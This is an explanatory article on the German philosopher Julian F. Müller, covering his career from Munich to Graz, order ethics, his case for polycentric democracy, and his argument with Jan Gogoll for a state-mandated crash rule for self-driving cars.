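# Julian F. Müller: career, political philosophy and work on self-driving cars

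## Who is Julian F. Müller, and how did his career lead from Munich to Graz?

Julian F. Müller is a German philosopher who has been Professor of Political Philosophy at the University of Graz, in Austria, since April 2024. His main book, *Political Pluralism, Disagreement and Justice* (2019), defends polycentric democracy, his proposal for many largely self-governing political units that compete under a common framework. In applied ethics, he and Jan Gogoll argued in a 2016 article that the state should prescribe one rule for how all self-driving cars distribute harm when a crash cannot be avoided. He has also written on migration, populism and the ethics of markets.

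At Graz, Müller leads the section of political philosophy, and by October 2026 he was also head of the philosophy department, according to the University of Graz's *Steering Team and Staff*. The department has a separate section for moral and political philosophy, led by Lukas Meyer. Müller's section studies how the rules of liberal societies can develop further under pressure from migration, populism, social media and artificial intelligence, according to the university's *Section of Political Philosophy*. His interest in rules goes back to his doctoral years in Munich.

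### Studies and posts

The dates here come from Müller's 2024 *Curriculum Vitae*. He began studying economics, philosophy and sinology (the study of Chinese language and culture) at Tübingen in October 2004. After two years he left for a Chinese language programme at Beijing Foreign Studies University, where he stayed until July 2007. From October 2008 to February 2011 he studied for an M.A. in philosophy and Chinese studies at Hamburg.

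The University of Graz says Müller lived and did research in China for many years, though the dated entries in his CV cover only his year in Beijing and some short visits. In November 2013 he gave two talks at the Unirule Institute of Economics in Beijing, one of them on Shenzhen, the city where the Chinese government tried out market reforms before extending them elsewhere. In October 2014 he gave three lectures at Renmin University, also in Beijing, on topics from his dissertation.

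He worked on that dissertation at the Technical University of Munich (TUM) from October 2011. He spent the first half of 2014 as a visitor at the University of Arizona, received his doctorate summa cum laude, the highest grade, in June 2015, and stayed in his Munich post until that September.

Between Munich and Graz, Müller spent eight and a half years as a postdoctoral researcher at Hamburg and at Brown University in the United States. He first spent ten months at Hamburg. In August 2016 he joined Brown's Political Theory Project, a research centre under the political theorist John Tomasi. He was there for Donald Trump's first election, and later told the University of Graz that students came back crying from the Democratic election parties. He returned to Hamburg in June 2018 and stayed until March 2024. Most of the work he is known for appeared during these eight and a half years, including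 the 2019 book and both of his journal articles on self-driving cars.

From November 2022 to March 2024, while holding the Hamburg post, Müller studied software engineering at 42 Berlin, a coding school without lecturers where students learn from projects and from one another. He lists no degree from the school. During the same period, he taught a course on the ethics of AI at Hamburg.

### The Munich chair and order ethics

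Müller had two doctoral advisers, Christoph Lütge and Thomas Schramme. Schramme, a philosopher, held a chair at Liverpool by 2024. Lütge has held TUM's chair of business ethics since 2010. Before that, he spent eleven years as assistant to the philosopher Karl Homann at Munich's other large university, the Ludwig Maximilian University (LMU). Lütge joined the German transport ministry's ethics commission on automated driving in 2016.

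In his CV, Müller names a school of TUM but no chair, though his link to Lütge's chair is well documented. On Lütge's page, TUM lists Müller's thesis among the doctorates completed there and notes that the Friedrich Naumann Foundation supported it. On the chair's research page, TUM lists the dissertation, the 2016 article on cars and a paper on order ethics as projects of the chair.

Order ethics (*Ordnungsethik*) is an approach that Homann and others developed in German business ethics from the early 1990s. Its adherents look for moral improvement in the rules and incentives people face, and expect much less from individual virtue. The paper on it that Müller wrote with Lütge and the management scholar Thomas Armbrüster came out online in December 2015 and in the *Journal of Business Ethics* in 2016. (Lütge spells his name Luetge in English.)

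*Order Ethics* (Luetge, Armbrüster and Müller, 2015) begins with a dispute between a company owner and a group of stakeholders. The owner thinks he has done all that morality requires of him by making profits and paying taxes. The stakeholders think he should also pay for a local day-care centre so that mothers can return to work. Both sides may be informed and mean well, yet never agree. Philosophers call this kind of lasting disagreement about facts or values "reasonable disagreement". It is unclear why either side should give up its moral convictions for a third theory that neither holds, such as utilitarianism, which would settle the dispute by adding up the benefits on each side.

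Contractarians respond by evaluating rules instead of individual cases. They consider rules justified if everyone bound by them has a self-interested reason to agree to them. People can agree on rules more easily than on cases because the more general a rule is, the harder it is for anyone to tell in advance whether they will win or lose by it. Luetge and colleagues adopt the American economist James Buchanan's version of contractarianism. Whereas John Rawls had imagined people choosing principles behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing their own place in society, Buchanan wanted to explain how real people, who are unequal and self-interested, could agree on a constitution through bargaining.

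This creates two difficulties for business ethics. Managers often want to know what to do where no law applies, and a theory about the basic rules of society doesn't cover this. Requiring everyone's consent also produces few rules. If some people reject a ban on trade in organs, for example, the trade stays legal. In the best-known attempt to fill the gap, Thomas Donaldson and Thomas Dunfee allowed industries and communities their own local contracts and added "hypernorms", basic moral norms that settle conflicts between these contracts. Luetge and colleagues object that the most important hypernorms do not rest on anyone's consent. They are another third standard of the kind that failed in the day-care quarrel. Order ethicists instead look for a change in formal or informal rules that benefits both parties.

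To explain corruption, which the three authors mention as a typical case, an order ethicist asks what the existing rules reward. The more usual response is to look for bad motives and demand more ethics courses in business schools. Suppose (the figures are invented) that two firms bid for a contract worth 10 million euros in profit, and that a bribe costs 2 million. If both stay honest, each has an even chance of winning and can expect 5 million. If only one pays the bribe, it wins the contract and keeps 8 million, while the honest firm gets nothing. If both pay, the chances are even again and each can expect 3 million. Each firm therefore does better by paying, whatever the other does, though both would do better if neither paid. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and a lecture on integrity will only hurt a firm that acts on it. If bribery also carries a penalty, such as a fine or exclusion from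 future bidding, that costs a briber more than 3 million on average, each firm does better by staying honest, whatever the other does and without any change in its managers' characters.

The example follows the reasons Luetge and colleagues give for working on rules. A new rule changes the situation for all participants at once, so nobody has to go first, and sanctions can back it up. Under the right rules, decent conduct is no longer a competitive disadvantage. They are less confident about international trade, where the legal framework is patchy and rivals can free-ride on a company that helps to build better institutions in a poor country. Here they recommend that companies form associations and bind themselves jointly, citing voluntary commitments in the oil industry as a case where this has worked. They admit that such rules may also discourage governments from making their own reforms.

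Both firms in the example gain from the penalty, but the official who used to take the bribes loses, and knows this beforehand. A contractarian can reply that even the official will be better off in the long run in a country without corruption. That is an empirical claim, and it will be false for some officials. Luetge and colleagues acknowledge that they designed order ethics for situations in which everyone can gain, and that people will have to share and make sacrifices where no such gain is in sight. They also assume, following Buchanan and Gordon Tullock, that most social problems can be framed as prisoner's dilemmas. The approach's reach depends heavily on this assumption, which they do not defend at length.

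Two years after leaving Munich, Müller disagreed with the school's defence of constitutional democracy. In another article whose title begins *Order Ethics*, Müller (2017) argued that order ethics should, by its own premises, give up constitutional democracy for polycentric democracy.

### The Mises book and three prizes

Müller published his first book, *Ludwig von Mises als Sozialphilosoph* ("Ludwig von Mises as a Social Philosopher"), in 2012, early in his doctoral years. Mises was an Austrian economist, a leading critic of socialist planning and a defender of a state that does little beyond protecting people and their property. The Friedrich Naumann Foundation, which is close to Germany's liberal party, the FDP, published the book and also supported Müller's doctorate. In 2013 he published a chapter comparing Mises's social philosophy with classical conceptions of liberalism. He returned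 to Mises in the 2017 article, drawing on him and Buchanan for a friendly critique of order ethics from a minimal-state perspective.

Müller received the first of his three prizes, the €3,000 Vernon Smith Essay Prize, in 2013, and spoke on "Rethinking Classical Liberalism" at the award ceremony in Liechtenstein in February 2014. The European Center of Austrian Economics Foundation (ECAEF) created the competition in 2008 to advance Austrian economics, the school to which Mises belonged, and accepts essays from authors up to the age of 30. Going by the amounts in ECAEF's *Vernon Smith Prize*, €3,000 is the second prize.

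In 2016 the University of Hamburg gave him its Werner von Melle Award, a dissertation prize worth €10,000, for advancing the concept of the open society. In 2017 he won his largest prize, the €20,000 Roman Herzog Award, for research on the social market economy, the German model of a competitive market within a framework of law and social insurance. The think tank that awards it honours three projects at a time, from any discipline, according to the Roman Herzog Institute's *Roman Herzog Research Prize*. In another year the three winners shared €35,000 and the third received €5,000, according to *Florian Spitzer Awarded Roman Herzog Institute Prize*, from the Institute for Advanced Studies (IHS) in Vienna. If the split was the same in 2017, Müller won first prize. TUM lists the Roman Herzog Award beside the title of his dissertation, so his Munich thesis probably earned him both awards.

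The Vernon Smith and Roman Herzog prizes exist to promote particular ideas about the economy, so they are good evidence of Müller's standing among German-speaking market liberals. His articles in journals such as *Philosophical Studies* and *Episteme* are a better guide to his standing among academic philosophers.

### Other people named Julian Müller

Searches for Müller's work also turn up a sociologist of the same name whose career closely overlaps with his. The sociologist Julian Müller also studied at Tübingen, worked for many years at LMU in Munich, held visiting professorships at Graz University of Technology in 2022 and 2023, and has been a senior lecturer at Hamburg since April 2025. He too writes about liberal democracy under pressure, often with Astrid Séville. LMU's page *Dr. Julian Müller* describes a research project on political communication that the two lead together.

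One of their joint books, *Politische Redeweisen* ("Political Ways of Speaking", 2024), is wrongly listed on the philosopher's profile at PhilPeople, an online directory of philosophers. The publication list in the University of Hamburg's *Dr. Julian Müller* confirms that the book is the sociologist's.

A second doubtful entry on the profile is a five-page piece in the *Deutsche Zeitschrift für Philosophie* that calls for more attention to the philosophical questions of technical progress. The entry gives the date as 2014 and the volume as 13, but the journal began in 1953, which puts volume 13 in the mid-1960s. Müller also leaves the piece out of his own list of publications, so it is almost certainly by someone else. The profile also lists one article on human smuggling twice, under 2018 and 2021.

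Conversely, the German library catalogue IxTheo mistakenly credits Luetge and colleagues' *Order Ethics* to a Julian Müller born in 1946. The article lists Müller's address as the philosophy department at Hamburg, where Julian F. Müller had started work two months before the journal accepted it.

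## What is polycentric democracy, and does Müller's case for it succeed?

In a polycentric democracy, many largely self-governing units try out different institutions under a common, democratically legitimated framework. Müller gives two main reasons for it: people could live under rules they accept, and testing rival political ideals would produce evidence for others to judge. The second reason holds up better, because the first depends on people moving to a unit whose rules they accept, and many can't move or don't want to.

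### From the dissertation to the book

Müller's CV lists two talks on a version of the idea in December 2013, in New York and Tokyo. They dealt with "free cities" and how the power to leave might help a democracy learn. According to the abstract on PhilPeople, his Munich dissertation, *Polycentric Democracy: Making Use of Diversity* (2015), took on the larger question of whether people with different moral standards could all judge some other political order superior to the present one.

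*Polycentric democracy* (Müller 2017) summarises the thesis in four pages of the *Erasmus Journal for Philosophy and Economics*. Its subtitle, "Using and defusing disagreements", fits both halves of Müller's case, that a society can learn from its disagreements and that it can make those that remain less heated. Routledge published the book, which had the working title *Capitalizing on Political Disagreement*, in 2019.

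### Escaping a modus vivendi

In *Political Pluralism, Disagreement and Justice*, Müller asks how a society can make disagreement about facts and norms benefit everyone. He starts from the claim that present democracies are a modus vivendi, an arrangement that people accept to keep the peace although each would prefer a different one. Socialists and libertarians, for example, both gain from settling their disputes through elections, but each side would replace the present system with its own ideal if it could persuade the others. Because their disagreement is reasonable, neither side can count on winning by argument.

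Müller tests any theory that offers a way out by imagining a realistic jury with a representative from each of the main moral and political schools: utilitarians, egalitarians, deliberative democrats, political realists, classical liberals and natural rights libertarians. The jurors must find either that the theory is conclusively justified or that adopting it would be a Pareto improvement, making at least one person better off and nobody worse off. A single juror with sufficient reason to object can veto it.

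Müller puts three well-known theories to the jury and thinks all of them fail, because each either assumes disagreement away or tries to contain it through discussion. John Rawls, in *A Theory of Justice*, reaches agreement through a veil of ignorance that hides, among other things, people's own ideas of a good life. The jurors have no such veil, so a natural rights libertarian among them has little reason to accept a choice that other people would make behind one, especially if it leads to a "property-owning democracy", in which the state spreads the ownership of capital widely.

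Amy Gutmann and Dennis Thompson, who defend deliberative democracy, acknowledge the disagreement and ask citizens to keep exchanging reasons that others could accept. But a juror who still disagrees after a long and fair discussion has to live under the majority's decision, much as now. James Buchanan, whose contractarianism order ethicists also use, wants a constitution that keeps government small. This appeals to people who expect, as he did, that markets and voluntary groups can solve most problems better than politics can, but egalitarians don't share that expectation.

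One reviewer of the book found Müller's verdicts brisk but fair, and wondered how newer theories would fare, such as those of Gerald Gaus, Kevin Vallier and Ryan Muldoon, who also start from deep disagreement. This omission matters less than it might because Vallier and Muldoon have themselves argued for something close to polycentric government, as Manor (2023) explains in *Essays on the Epistemology of Polycentricity and Democracy*.

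### Learning from trials

Müller thinks all three theories treat disagreement as a nuisance, and he would rather make use of it. One way is discussion, which he grants lets experts pool their knowledge and lets people see sides of a problem they had missed. But he thinks discussion has limits, and he cites psychological research on group discussion, the cost of consulting large numbers of people and how little one person can take in. The alternative is to let many groups try their own solutions at the same time. Dissenters can then gather evidence without first getting everyone's agreement, and a good result can spread gradually.

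Müller (2023), in *Epistemic Democracy*, works this out in a small model. He addresses it to epistemic democrats, who defend democracy on the grounds that it finds good answers to public problems. Three factions share a goal but weigh the evidence differently. The largest, with 65% of the votes, favours policy A, while 25% favour B and 10% favour C, which is the best policy. After a flawless discussion the majority adopts A, which helps somewhat, and the country keeps it.

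Müller calls C a "hidden champion" because it is the best proposal but the available evidence does not favour it. The smallest faction could convince the others only by trying C, and they won't let it because the evidence is missing. Suppose instead that each faction may carry out its own policy in a separate place. C does well and B achieves little, so the second faction switches to C. The majority at first doubts that the effects will last, but switches some years later.

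None of this would be necessary if people could always recognise the best proposal once somebody had made it. Müller criticises a model of deliberation in which Hélène Landemore and Scott Page assume that people can. In one of their examples, residents who want to make a dark bridge safe improve on each other's suggestions until they find the best one. This works for a bridge because most people can tell whether a proposal would help, but it works less well for a pension system, where that is harder to judge.

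Müller's own model simplifies the problem in a different way, since he stipulates that the factions want the same thing and that a good policy will show good results. The results of real trials are harder to interpret. He reports a large body of research showing that governments learn from each other's policies. The same research shows that they also copy policies under pressure from other governments, to keep up with competitors, or simply to imitate, so a policy can spread without having worked.

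Gaus has warned that nobody can change one rule in a society and hold everything else constant. Müller replied in 2018 that citizens need to solve their problems more than they need to explain the solution. If one new city made Rawls's property-owning democracy work, that would be worth knowing even if nobody could say which of its rules were responsible. This is a good answer for the city itself, but a second city that wants to copy the first needs some idea of which rules to copy and whether they would work for different people.

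According to its summary on PhilPeople, *Epistemic Democracy: Beyond Knowledge Exploitation* replies that a society's ability to solve problems depends on both how much knowledge it has and how well it uses that knowledge. Müller argues that epistemic democrats have attended only to how well knowledge is used.

### The framework and the units

In his 2017 article on order ethics, Müller starts from Karl Homann's principle that the greatest loss from any choice usually lies in better alternatives that nobody has discovered yet. If this also holds for political orders, a good order should let people keep searching for a better one to replace it. Müller asks which rules would speed up this search, and bases his answer on markets and science, where many people compete under shared rules.

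Müller uses cancer research to illustrate how a political framework would rule out some experiments and encourage others. Basic rights stop doctors from experimenting on people against their will, which narrows the range of possible trials, and public grants increase the number of trials within that range. Müller admits that even a morally right prohibition prevents society from learning what the banned experiments might have shown. The framework must also limit externalities, the harms that one unit's choices impose on others.

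The units could run their own social security, health care and prisons, and set their own taxes. Müller thinks turning an existing country into such a loose federation, though the obvious model, is too big a change to win majorities. He proposes starting with "experimental institutional zones". A state would give this status to an existing city or, as with Shenzhen, to mostly empty land, which costs more but allows more radical experiments. Most citizens would notice little at first. Parties that now block each other's plans could also agree to let each other have a zone. Müller thinks a zone could even test anarcho-capitalism, in which people buy protection on the market instead of relying on a state. He leaves open which proposals should come first.

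The zones resemble the economist Paul Romer's charter cities, which would have their own laws, with foreign countries as guarantors. Müller argued for charter cities in "Advancing Justice by Appealing to Self-Interest", published in *The Ethics of Immigration in a Non-Ideal World*, a 2016 special issue of Moral Philosophy and Politics. A year later he wrote that Romer's cities are meant to develop poor regions, whereas his own zones are meant for discovering better institutions.

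Robert Nozick and Chandran Kukathas had already imagined societies made up of many communities. In Nozick's *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), people found, join and leave communities as they please, under a minimal state that protects their rights. In Kukathas's *The Liberal Archipelago* (2003), many authorities exist side by side and leave each other alone. Müller's framework does more than either, because citizens supervise it democratically and can use it to steer the competition so that the whole society learns. The contrast with Nozick is partly one of degree, since Nozick, as Manor notes, also thought of his communities as a filter for finding out which institutions suit people.

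### The two arguments

The Amelioration Argument concerns people who will go on disagreeing whatever the evidence:

1. Reasonable people disagree deeply about which institutions are just.
2. Forcing them all to live under one set of institutions, which some of them find oppressive, causes conflict.
3. In a polycentric democracy, they can live in different units, under institutions they regard as right.
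4. A polycentric democracy therefore reduces the conflict that disagreement causes.

The Unblocking Utopia Argument concerns people whom evidence might still persuade:

1. Supporters of a political ideal often cannot convince others, because nobody has let them try it.
2. A polycentric democracy lets supporters of many ideals try them at the same time.
3. The trials can produce decisive evidence for or against an ideal, and people can move to the units that do well.
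4. A polycentric democracy therefore gives each ideal a way to win people over that it lacks today.

Müller and Lütge wrote about competition between welfare systems as early as 2014, and welfare is a good test case. Suppose a country lets each of its three regions run its own welfare system. The first pays generous benefits out of taxes, the second makes people save in personal accounts for hard times, and the third pays everyone a small basic income.

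Before the reform, citizens disagree about whether generous benefits keep people out of work. Müller calls this a shallow disagreement, meaning one about facts. They also disagree about whether someone who could work but chooses not to has any claim on everyone else, which is a deep disagreement, or one about values. After ten years, employment figures from the three regions may settle much of the factual disagreement. No figures will settle the moral one, but a taxpayer who resents supporting people who choose not to work can move to the second region, and someone who thinks that support is a right can move to the first. Müller seems to put more weight on shallow disagreement. At a 2019 panel on his book, he spoke on why it should concern us more than deep disagreement.

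When people move between regions, the regions' results become harder to compare. If the first region has planned for 100,000 claimants and 30,000 more arrive from elsewhere, its costs may rise by 30% even if the scheme is not at fault. High earners may leave at the same time to escape the taxes. The framework could make newcomers wait five years for benefits, which would give a cleaner comparison but make moving harder for the people with the most reason to move.

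### Objections

Müller's CV lists two reviews of the book, both from 2021. Paul Dragos Aligica wrote one of them for the journal *Public Choice* (Aligica 2021, in *Julian F. Müller*). Aligica knows the subject very well, but he is hardly an outside judge. He had already endorsed the book for its publisher as an important contribution to the literature on polycentric governance. Müller's account of polycentric systems also draws on work by Aligica and Vlad Tarko, and Müller names Aligica as a referee on his CV.

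The other reviewer, who admired the book, raised the problem of doctrines that claim to hold for everyone. A Catholic integralist, who wants the state to follow the Church's teaching, does not want a Catholic region next door to a secular one and may prefer the present system, with its small chance of converting the whole country. The reviewer also counts utilitarianism among these doctrines, and a utilitarian sits on Müller's jury. If that juror objects, polycentric democracy fails the test Müller used against Rawls.

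The utilitarian probably has less reason to object than the integralist, because utilitarians want whatever makes people best off, and better evidence about this helps them. Müller can offer the integralist the bargain from his 2017 article. Other parties block integralist plans today, and a zone would at least give integralists a chance to show what their plans can do. This may satisfy believers who expect good results to win converts, but it offers nothing to those who think a neighbour's wrong laws are wrong whatever their results.

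The same reviewer doubts that enough people will move, since they may care more about the families, friends and traditions they have where they live than about better institutions. Müller acknowledges this difficulty in the book, and adds in the 2023 article that ways of opting out are sometimes infeasible or undesirable and that societies should probably decide on them case by case.

The argument from learning can still hold, since people in a region can see what happens elsewhere and change their own policy. The Amelioration Argument is weakened more, because a woman who stays with an ageing parent in a region whose laws she finds oppressive gains little from a better region elsewhere. She may even be worse off if the people who agreed with her have left and can no longer vote with her.

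Manor's University of Maryland dissertation makes a more general challenge and discusses Müller by name. Manor distinguishes two kinds of polycentric order. In a laissez-faire order, people may found any unit whose members consent to it, and may leave unless a contract binds them. In a planned order, the rules restrict these freedoms. Manor argues that the moral case, which rests on freedom and conscience, supports laissez-faire, while the epistemic case supports planning. One reason is that experiments need controls to support conclusions about causes. Another is that a society should put most of its resources into the theories it finds most credible, so that a theory with a probability of 0.8 gets more trials than one with 0.1.

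Müller makes both cases, although Manor places him among the philosophers who make the epistemic one. His Amelioration Argument needs free movement, and his Unblocking Utopia Argument needs good data. These requirements conflict over the waiting period in the welfare example. Müller can reply that his framework already involves some planning. He also has a reason to reject Manor's advice about credible theories, because a hidden champion is a policy that the majority finds less credible than it should. The objection about controls is harder for him to answer.

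Disagreement can also return between jurisdictions. Limbaugh (2021), in *Still Thin but Thicker than Thin*, objects that the most developed polycentric models in political philosophy overlook such disputes, which again require the general agreement that the models were meant to do without. Müller does expect the framework to limit externalities, though in 2018 he left open how. The citizens whose disagreements made separate regions attractive must also agree on what counts as an externality, for example whether a region that allows factory farming imposes one on neighbours who think it a grave wrong.

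More recently, Müller has questioned whether better decisions always make a procedure better overall. In *An egalitarian challenge to increasing epistemic value in democracy*, Müller and Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2023) imagine 100 court cases between rich and poor parties, in which each side deserves to win 50. The court decides 80 cases correctly and its mistakes fall evenly, so each side wins 40 cases it deserves to win and 10 it doesn't. Then the rich hire a law firm that prevents the ten mistakes against them. The court now decides 90 cases correctly, but the rich win 60 and the poor 40. If the firm also wins one case that the poor side should have won, the court still decides 89 cases correctly, more than at the start, but the poor win only 39 of the 50 cases they deserve to win.

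Müller and Ebrahimi Afrouzi argue that it matters who bears the errors as well as how many there are, and that reasonable people can disagree about how to trade one against the other. They do not claim that the court was better before. In a footnote, they list Müller's 2018 article among the works that ask how to improve decisions but pay little attention to whether this is generally desirable. The concern about who bears the errors also applies to polycentric democracy. If mainly the young and well-off move to the regions with the best institutions, the country as a whole may find better answers while the people who stay behind live with the failed experiments.

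## How did Müller come to write on self-driving cars, and what did he argue?

Müller wrote all three of his publications on self-driving cars with Jan Gogoll, a behavioural economist and ethicist who also worked at the Munich chair of business ethics. They want the state to prescribe one crash rule, or "ethics setting", for all cars. If users could choose their own, they argue, most would protect themselves and everyone would be less safe. The argument is convincing for people who cannot predict which position they will be in in a crash, but much less so for people who can.

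### How the collaboration began

Gogoll and Müller most likely met at the chair. Gogoll later moved to bidt, a Bavarian research institute for digital transformation, and works on autonomous driving, game theory and ethical software development, according to bidt's *Dr. Jan Gogoll*. The method, order ethics, probably came from Munich too. In 2014 Müller and Lütge proposed extending it from business to applied ethics in general, according to the paper's abstract on PhilPeople. It suits crash rules well because engineers must set them in advance and informed people disagree about what they should be.

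Müller had left Munich by the time he and Gogoll were working on the article. His CV lists a course called "Digital Ethics" that he taught at Hamburg in the winter of 2015/16, and the two were checking sources for the article in February and April 2016. Germany's ethics commission on automated driving could not have prompted the article, because the transport ministry did not appoint it until that July.

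A debate in the press more likely prompted Müller to write on the subject. In June 2014 the philosopher Jason Millar complained in *An ethical dilemma* (2014), published on Robohub, that hardly anyone was discussing who should decide how a driverless car crashes. That August another philosopher, Patrick Lin, wrote in *Wired* that adjustable ethics settings were a terrible idea, and a month later Millar argued there that users should have a say. Gogoll and Müller cite all three pieces.

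### The case for one setting

Millar's best-known example is the tunnel problem. A self-driving car with one person inside is about to enter a narrow tunnel when a child falls in its path. The car can run over the child, or hit the wall and kill its passenger. Nobody expects a human driver to apply a moral principle in that second. A computer doesn't panic and can process far more information. It also needs some default reaction, even if nobody has given it an instruction for such a case.

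In *Autonomous Cars*, Gogoll and Müller (2016) start from the fact that people disagree deeply about what this reaction should be. Liberal societies usually handle such disagreements by letting individuals decide for themselves, as they do with religion. For cars, this would mean letting each user choose a personal ethics setting (PES). A PES respects autonomy, and neither the government nor the manufacturers have to claim moral authority over questions of life and death.

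The trouble is that one user's choice affects the safety of everyone else. The following example is an illustration, simpler than the model in the article. A car carries one person, and two others are in its way. Either the occupant dies or the other two do, and the occupant's setting decides which. Johanna, to borrow a name from the article, is equally likely to be any of the three people. Her risk of death depends on her own setting and on everyone else's:

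| | All other cars minimise deaths | All other cars are selfish |
|---|---|---|
| Johanna's car minimises deaths | 1/3 | 1 |
| Johanna's car is selfish | 0 | 2/3 |

If every car minimises deaths, the occupant always dies, so Johanna dies a third of the time. If every car is selfish, the other two people always die, so she dies two thirds of the time. If only her car is selfish, she always survives, because her car saves her when she is inside and other people's cars save her when she is not. If only her car minimises deaths, she dies in every position.

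Johanna is therefore safer with the selfish setting whatever other people choose. The same is true of everyone else, but if they all choose it, each person's risk doubles from 1/3 to 2/3, which makes this a prisoner's dilemma. According to *Autonomous cars*, a set of student slides by Pan (2022), the article's own model has three people in two cars. One person dies if the cars minimise harm, while an expected 1.5 die if the cars are selfish, presumably because either car is then equally likely to be the one that saves its occupants. Each person's risk rises from 1/3 to 1/2.

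People with moral motives face the dilemma too. Many would accept a greater risk to save a larger group, but only if others did the same, and they would resent dying so that a selfish user could live. Hübner and White (2018) reconstruct the argument in *Crash Algorithms for Autonomous Cars* and explain that such people gradually switch to the selfish setting as well. There may be many selfish users to start this process. In *No Ethics Settings for Autonomous Vehicles*, Bracanović cites a poll in which 64% of participants would sacrifice a child to save themselves.

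Social pressure is unlikely to prevent this, because users choose their settings in private and strangers cannot check them. Gogoll and Müller think manufacturers around the world would find it hard to agree on a common standard, especially if customers wanted something else. They conclude that the state must prescribe a mandatory ethics setting (MES) through an industry standard that binds manufacturers directly. The setting would follow the maxim "Minimize the harm for all people affected!"

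They leave open how to weigh lives (for example, whether age should matter) and whether "all people affected" includes pedestrians or only people in vehicles. The second question matters a great deal for a contractarian argument. Pedestrians have no reason to agree to the rule if their deaths do not count. If their deaths do count, people who spend much time in cars and little on foot give up more than they gain.

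### Does everyone gain?

Suppose Johanna always drives alone and is always the occupant in the example. She dies in every such crash if all cars minimise deaths and survives every one if all cars are selfish, so she would rather all cars were selfish. More generally, if she is the lone occupant in a share *p* of these crashes, her risk of dying is *p* when all cars minimise deaths and 1 − *p* when all are selfish. The mandatory rule is better for her only if *p* is below one half.

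Gogoll and Müller come close to this point when they ask whether their rule would encourage people to share cars to make themselves less likely targets. They would welcome more car sharing for environmental reasons, and think it very unlikely that many people would pay others to ride with them. But if the rule makes people safer when they ride together, people who usually travel alone bear more of the risk.

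Hübner and White compare the argument to one by the economist John Harsanyi, who asked what distribution of goods a self-interested person would choose for a society if they had an equal chance of being anyone in it. Such a person would choose the distribution with the highest average, because the average is what they can expect to get. Harsanyi used the equal chances as a moral device to keep people from favouring themselves, whereas Gogoll and Müller treat them as a fact about crashes. In real crashes the chances are only roughly equal, because a commuter who drives alone and a mother who drives with three children each know a good deal about the positions they are likely to be in.

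The best reply is that a rule for all cars will last for decades. The lone commuter may have children later, will sometimes take a taxi with friends, and cares about her relatives' safety. She also gains if the rule saves lives in other kinds of crashes. Most people will therefore probably gain from the rule over a lifetime, but contractarians need everyone to have a reason to agree to it.

Even people who would gain from the rule may not want it. In 2016 surveys by Jean-François Bonnefon, Azim Shariff and Iyad Rahwan, summarised in Science in the Classroom's *Driving on autopilot*, participants disapproved of laws that would make cars minimise casualties, and said they would be less willing to buy such cars. A mandate could then lead to more deaths by delaying the switch to safer vehicles. Suppose (the figures are invented) that human drivers cause 1,000 deaths a year, self-driving cars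 would cause 100, and the rule would prevent 10 of those. If the rule delays the switch by a year, 900 more people die, and the rule would take 90 years to save that many.

### Offsetting lives

Hübner and White mainly object that the same reasoning would justify the "survival lottery", a thought experiment by the philosopher John Harris. Whenever two or more patients need organs, a computer picks a healthy person at random, and doctors kill that person to save the patients. Anyone is more likely to need an organ than to be picked, so a self-interested person should welcome the lottery, though most people find it appalling.

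Hübner and White think both the lottery and the harm-minimising rule overlook the difference between people already involved in an emergency and people who are not. For example, a car whose brakes fail might save two people in its lane by mounting the pavement and killing a pedestrian. Hübner and White would keep harm minimisation but add constraints to protect uninvolved people like the pedestrian. Gogoll and Müller could accept such a constraint if everyone had reason to want it, perhaps because everyone sometimes wants to walk without fear of cars, but they would then have to add an exception to their maxim.

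Bracanović goes further and rejects ethics settings altogether. He accepts that personal settings would lead to a prisoner's dilemma, and even grants that a mandatory setting would save the most lives. He has three objections to it:

- It takes moral decisions away from individuals in the situations where those decisions matter most.
- It uses people merely as means, by sacrificing some to save a larger number of others.
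- It could have harmful side effects, because people would live in fear that a car might sacrifice them for being in the wrong place.

The first two objections echo the German ethics commission's 2017 report. The commission warned that the state would be acting paternalistically if it prescribed a "correct" ethical choice, and held that "human lives must not be 'offset' against each other". But it also said that general programming to reduce the number of injuries may be justifiable.

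In 2022 Gogoll and Müller returned to the subject with an eight-page chapter, "Defending the order ethics approach to the ethics of crashing", in Lütge and Thejls Ziegler's *Evolving Business Ethics*. Order ethics has a reply to the charge that it uses people as means. Bracanović himself says that treating people this way is wrong only if they have not consented and nobody can reasonably presume that they would. If a rule lowers everyone's risk, their consent is easy to presume. This reply depends on the claim that everyone gains, so it fails for people who can expect to lose.

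A second reply, which doesn't depend on consent, is that the surgeon in the lottery needs the victim's organs, so the victim's death is the means of saving the others. A car that swerves away from two people and hits a third would also have saved the two if the third person had not been there. The third person's death is therefore a side effect of the rescue, though it may still be wrong.

Bracanović's objection about autonomy also applies to his own proposal. A car with no ethics setting gives its occupant no more choice than one with a mandatory setting, and its engineers' programming still determines whether it brakes, swerves or carries on. Bracanović says that his argument about fear is a conceptual comparison, not an empirical claim about people's psychology. But he also predicts that under a mandatory setting few people could say that people like them are rarely killed, which is hard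 to reconcile with his concession that such a setting would minimise deaths.

### The law and the debate in 2025

Germany has adopted part of Gogoll and Müller's position. Its Act on Autonomous Driving came into force in July 2021 as the first national framework for "level four" vehicles (Kriebitz, Max and Lütge, *The German Act on Autonomous Driving*, 2022). Such vehicles drive themselves under defined conditions without needing a human to take over. The European Union followed with its own regulation in August 2022 (Kirchmair, *How to Regulate Moral Dilemmas Involving Self-Driving Cars*).

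As Hölzer (2025) explains in *Enter Technico*, the German Act requires a car's accident-avoidance system to be designed to avoid and reduce harm. If the system cannot avoid harming one thing or another, it must give human life the highest priority. If it cannot avoid harming one person or another, it may not weigh them by personal characteristics. These requirements amount to a mandatory setting, since they bind every vehicle and leave users no choice. They answer one question that Gogoll and Müller left open by forbidding cars to take age into account, but they do not clearly settle whether a car may kill one person to save two.

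United Nations rules for automated lane-keeping systems, a lower level of automation, come closer to an answer. Under Regulation 157, a car may swerve only if swerving is at least as safe for its occupants and other road users as braking, does not cause a collision with anyone else, and does not force another vehicle to brake harder than is manageable. Minimising deaths can require steering into one person to save two, which these rules forbid.

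Hölzer, who works on the ethics of automated driving at Mercedes-Benz and wrote the article as a doctoral student in Hamburg, thinks cars should brake by default in all crash scenarios. Present systems cannot reliably detect a person's age and cannot always tell how many people are in front of them. A rule based on the number of lives at stake is of little use if cars often get that number wrong. Swerving also creates new risks that are hard to estimate, especially if the car leaves the road.

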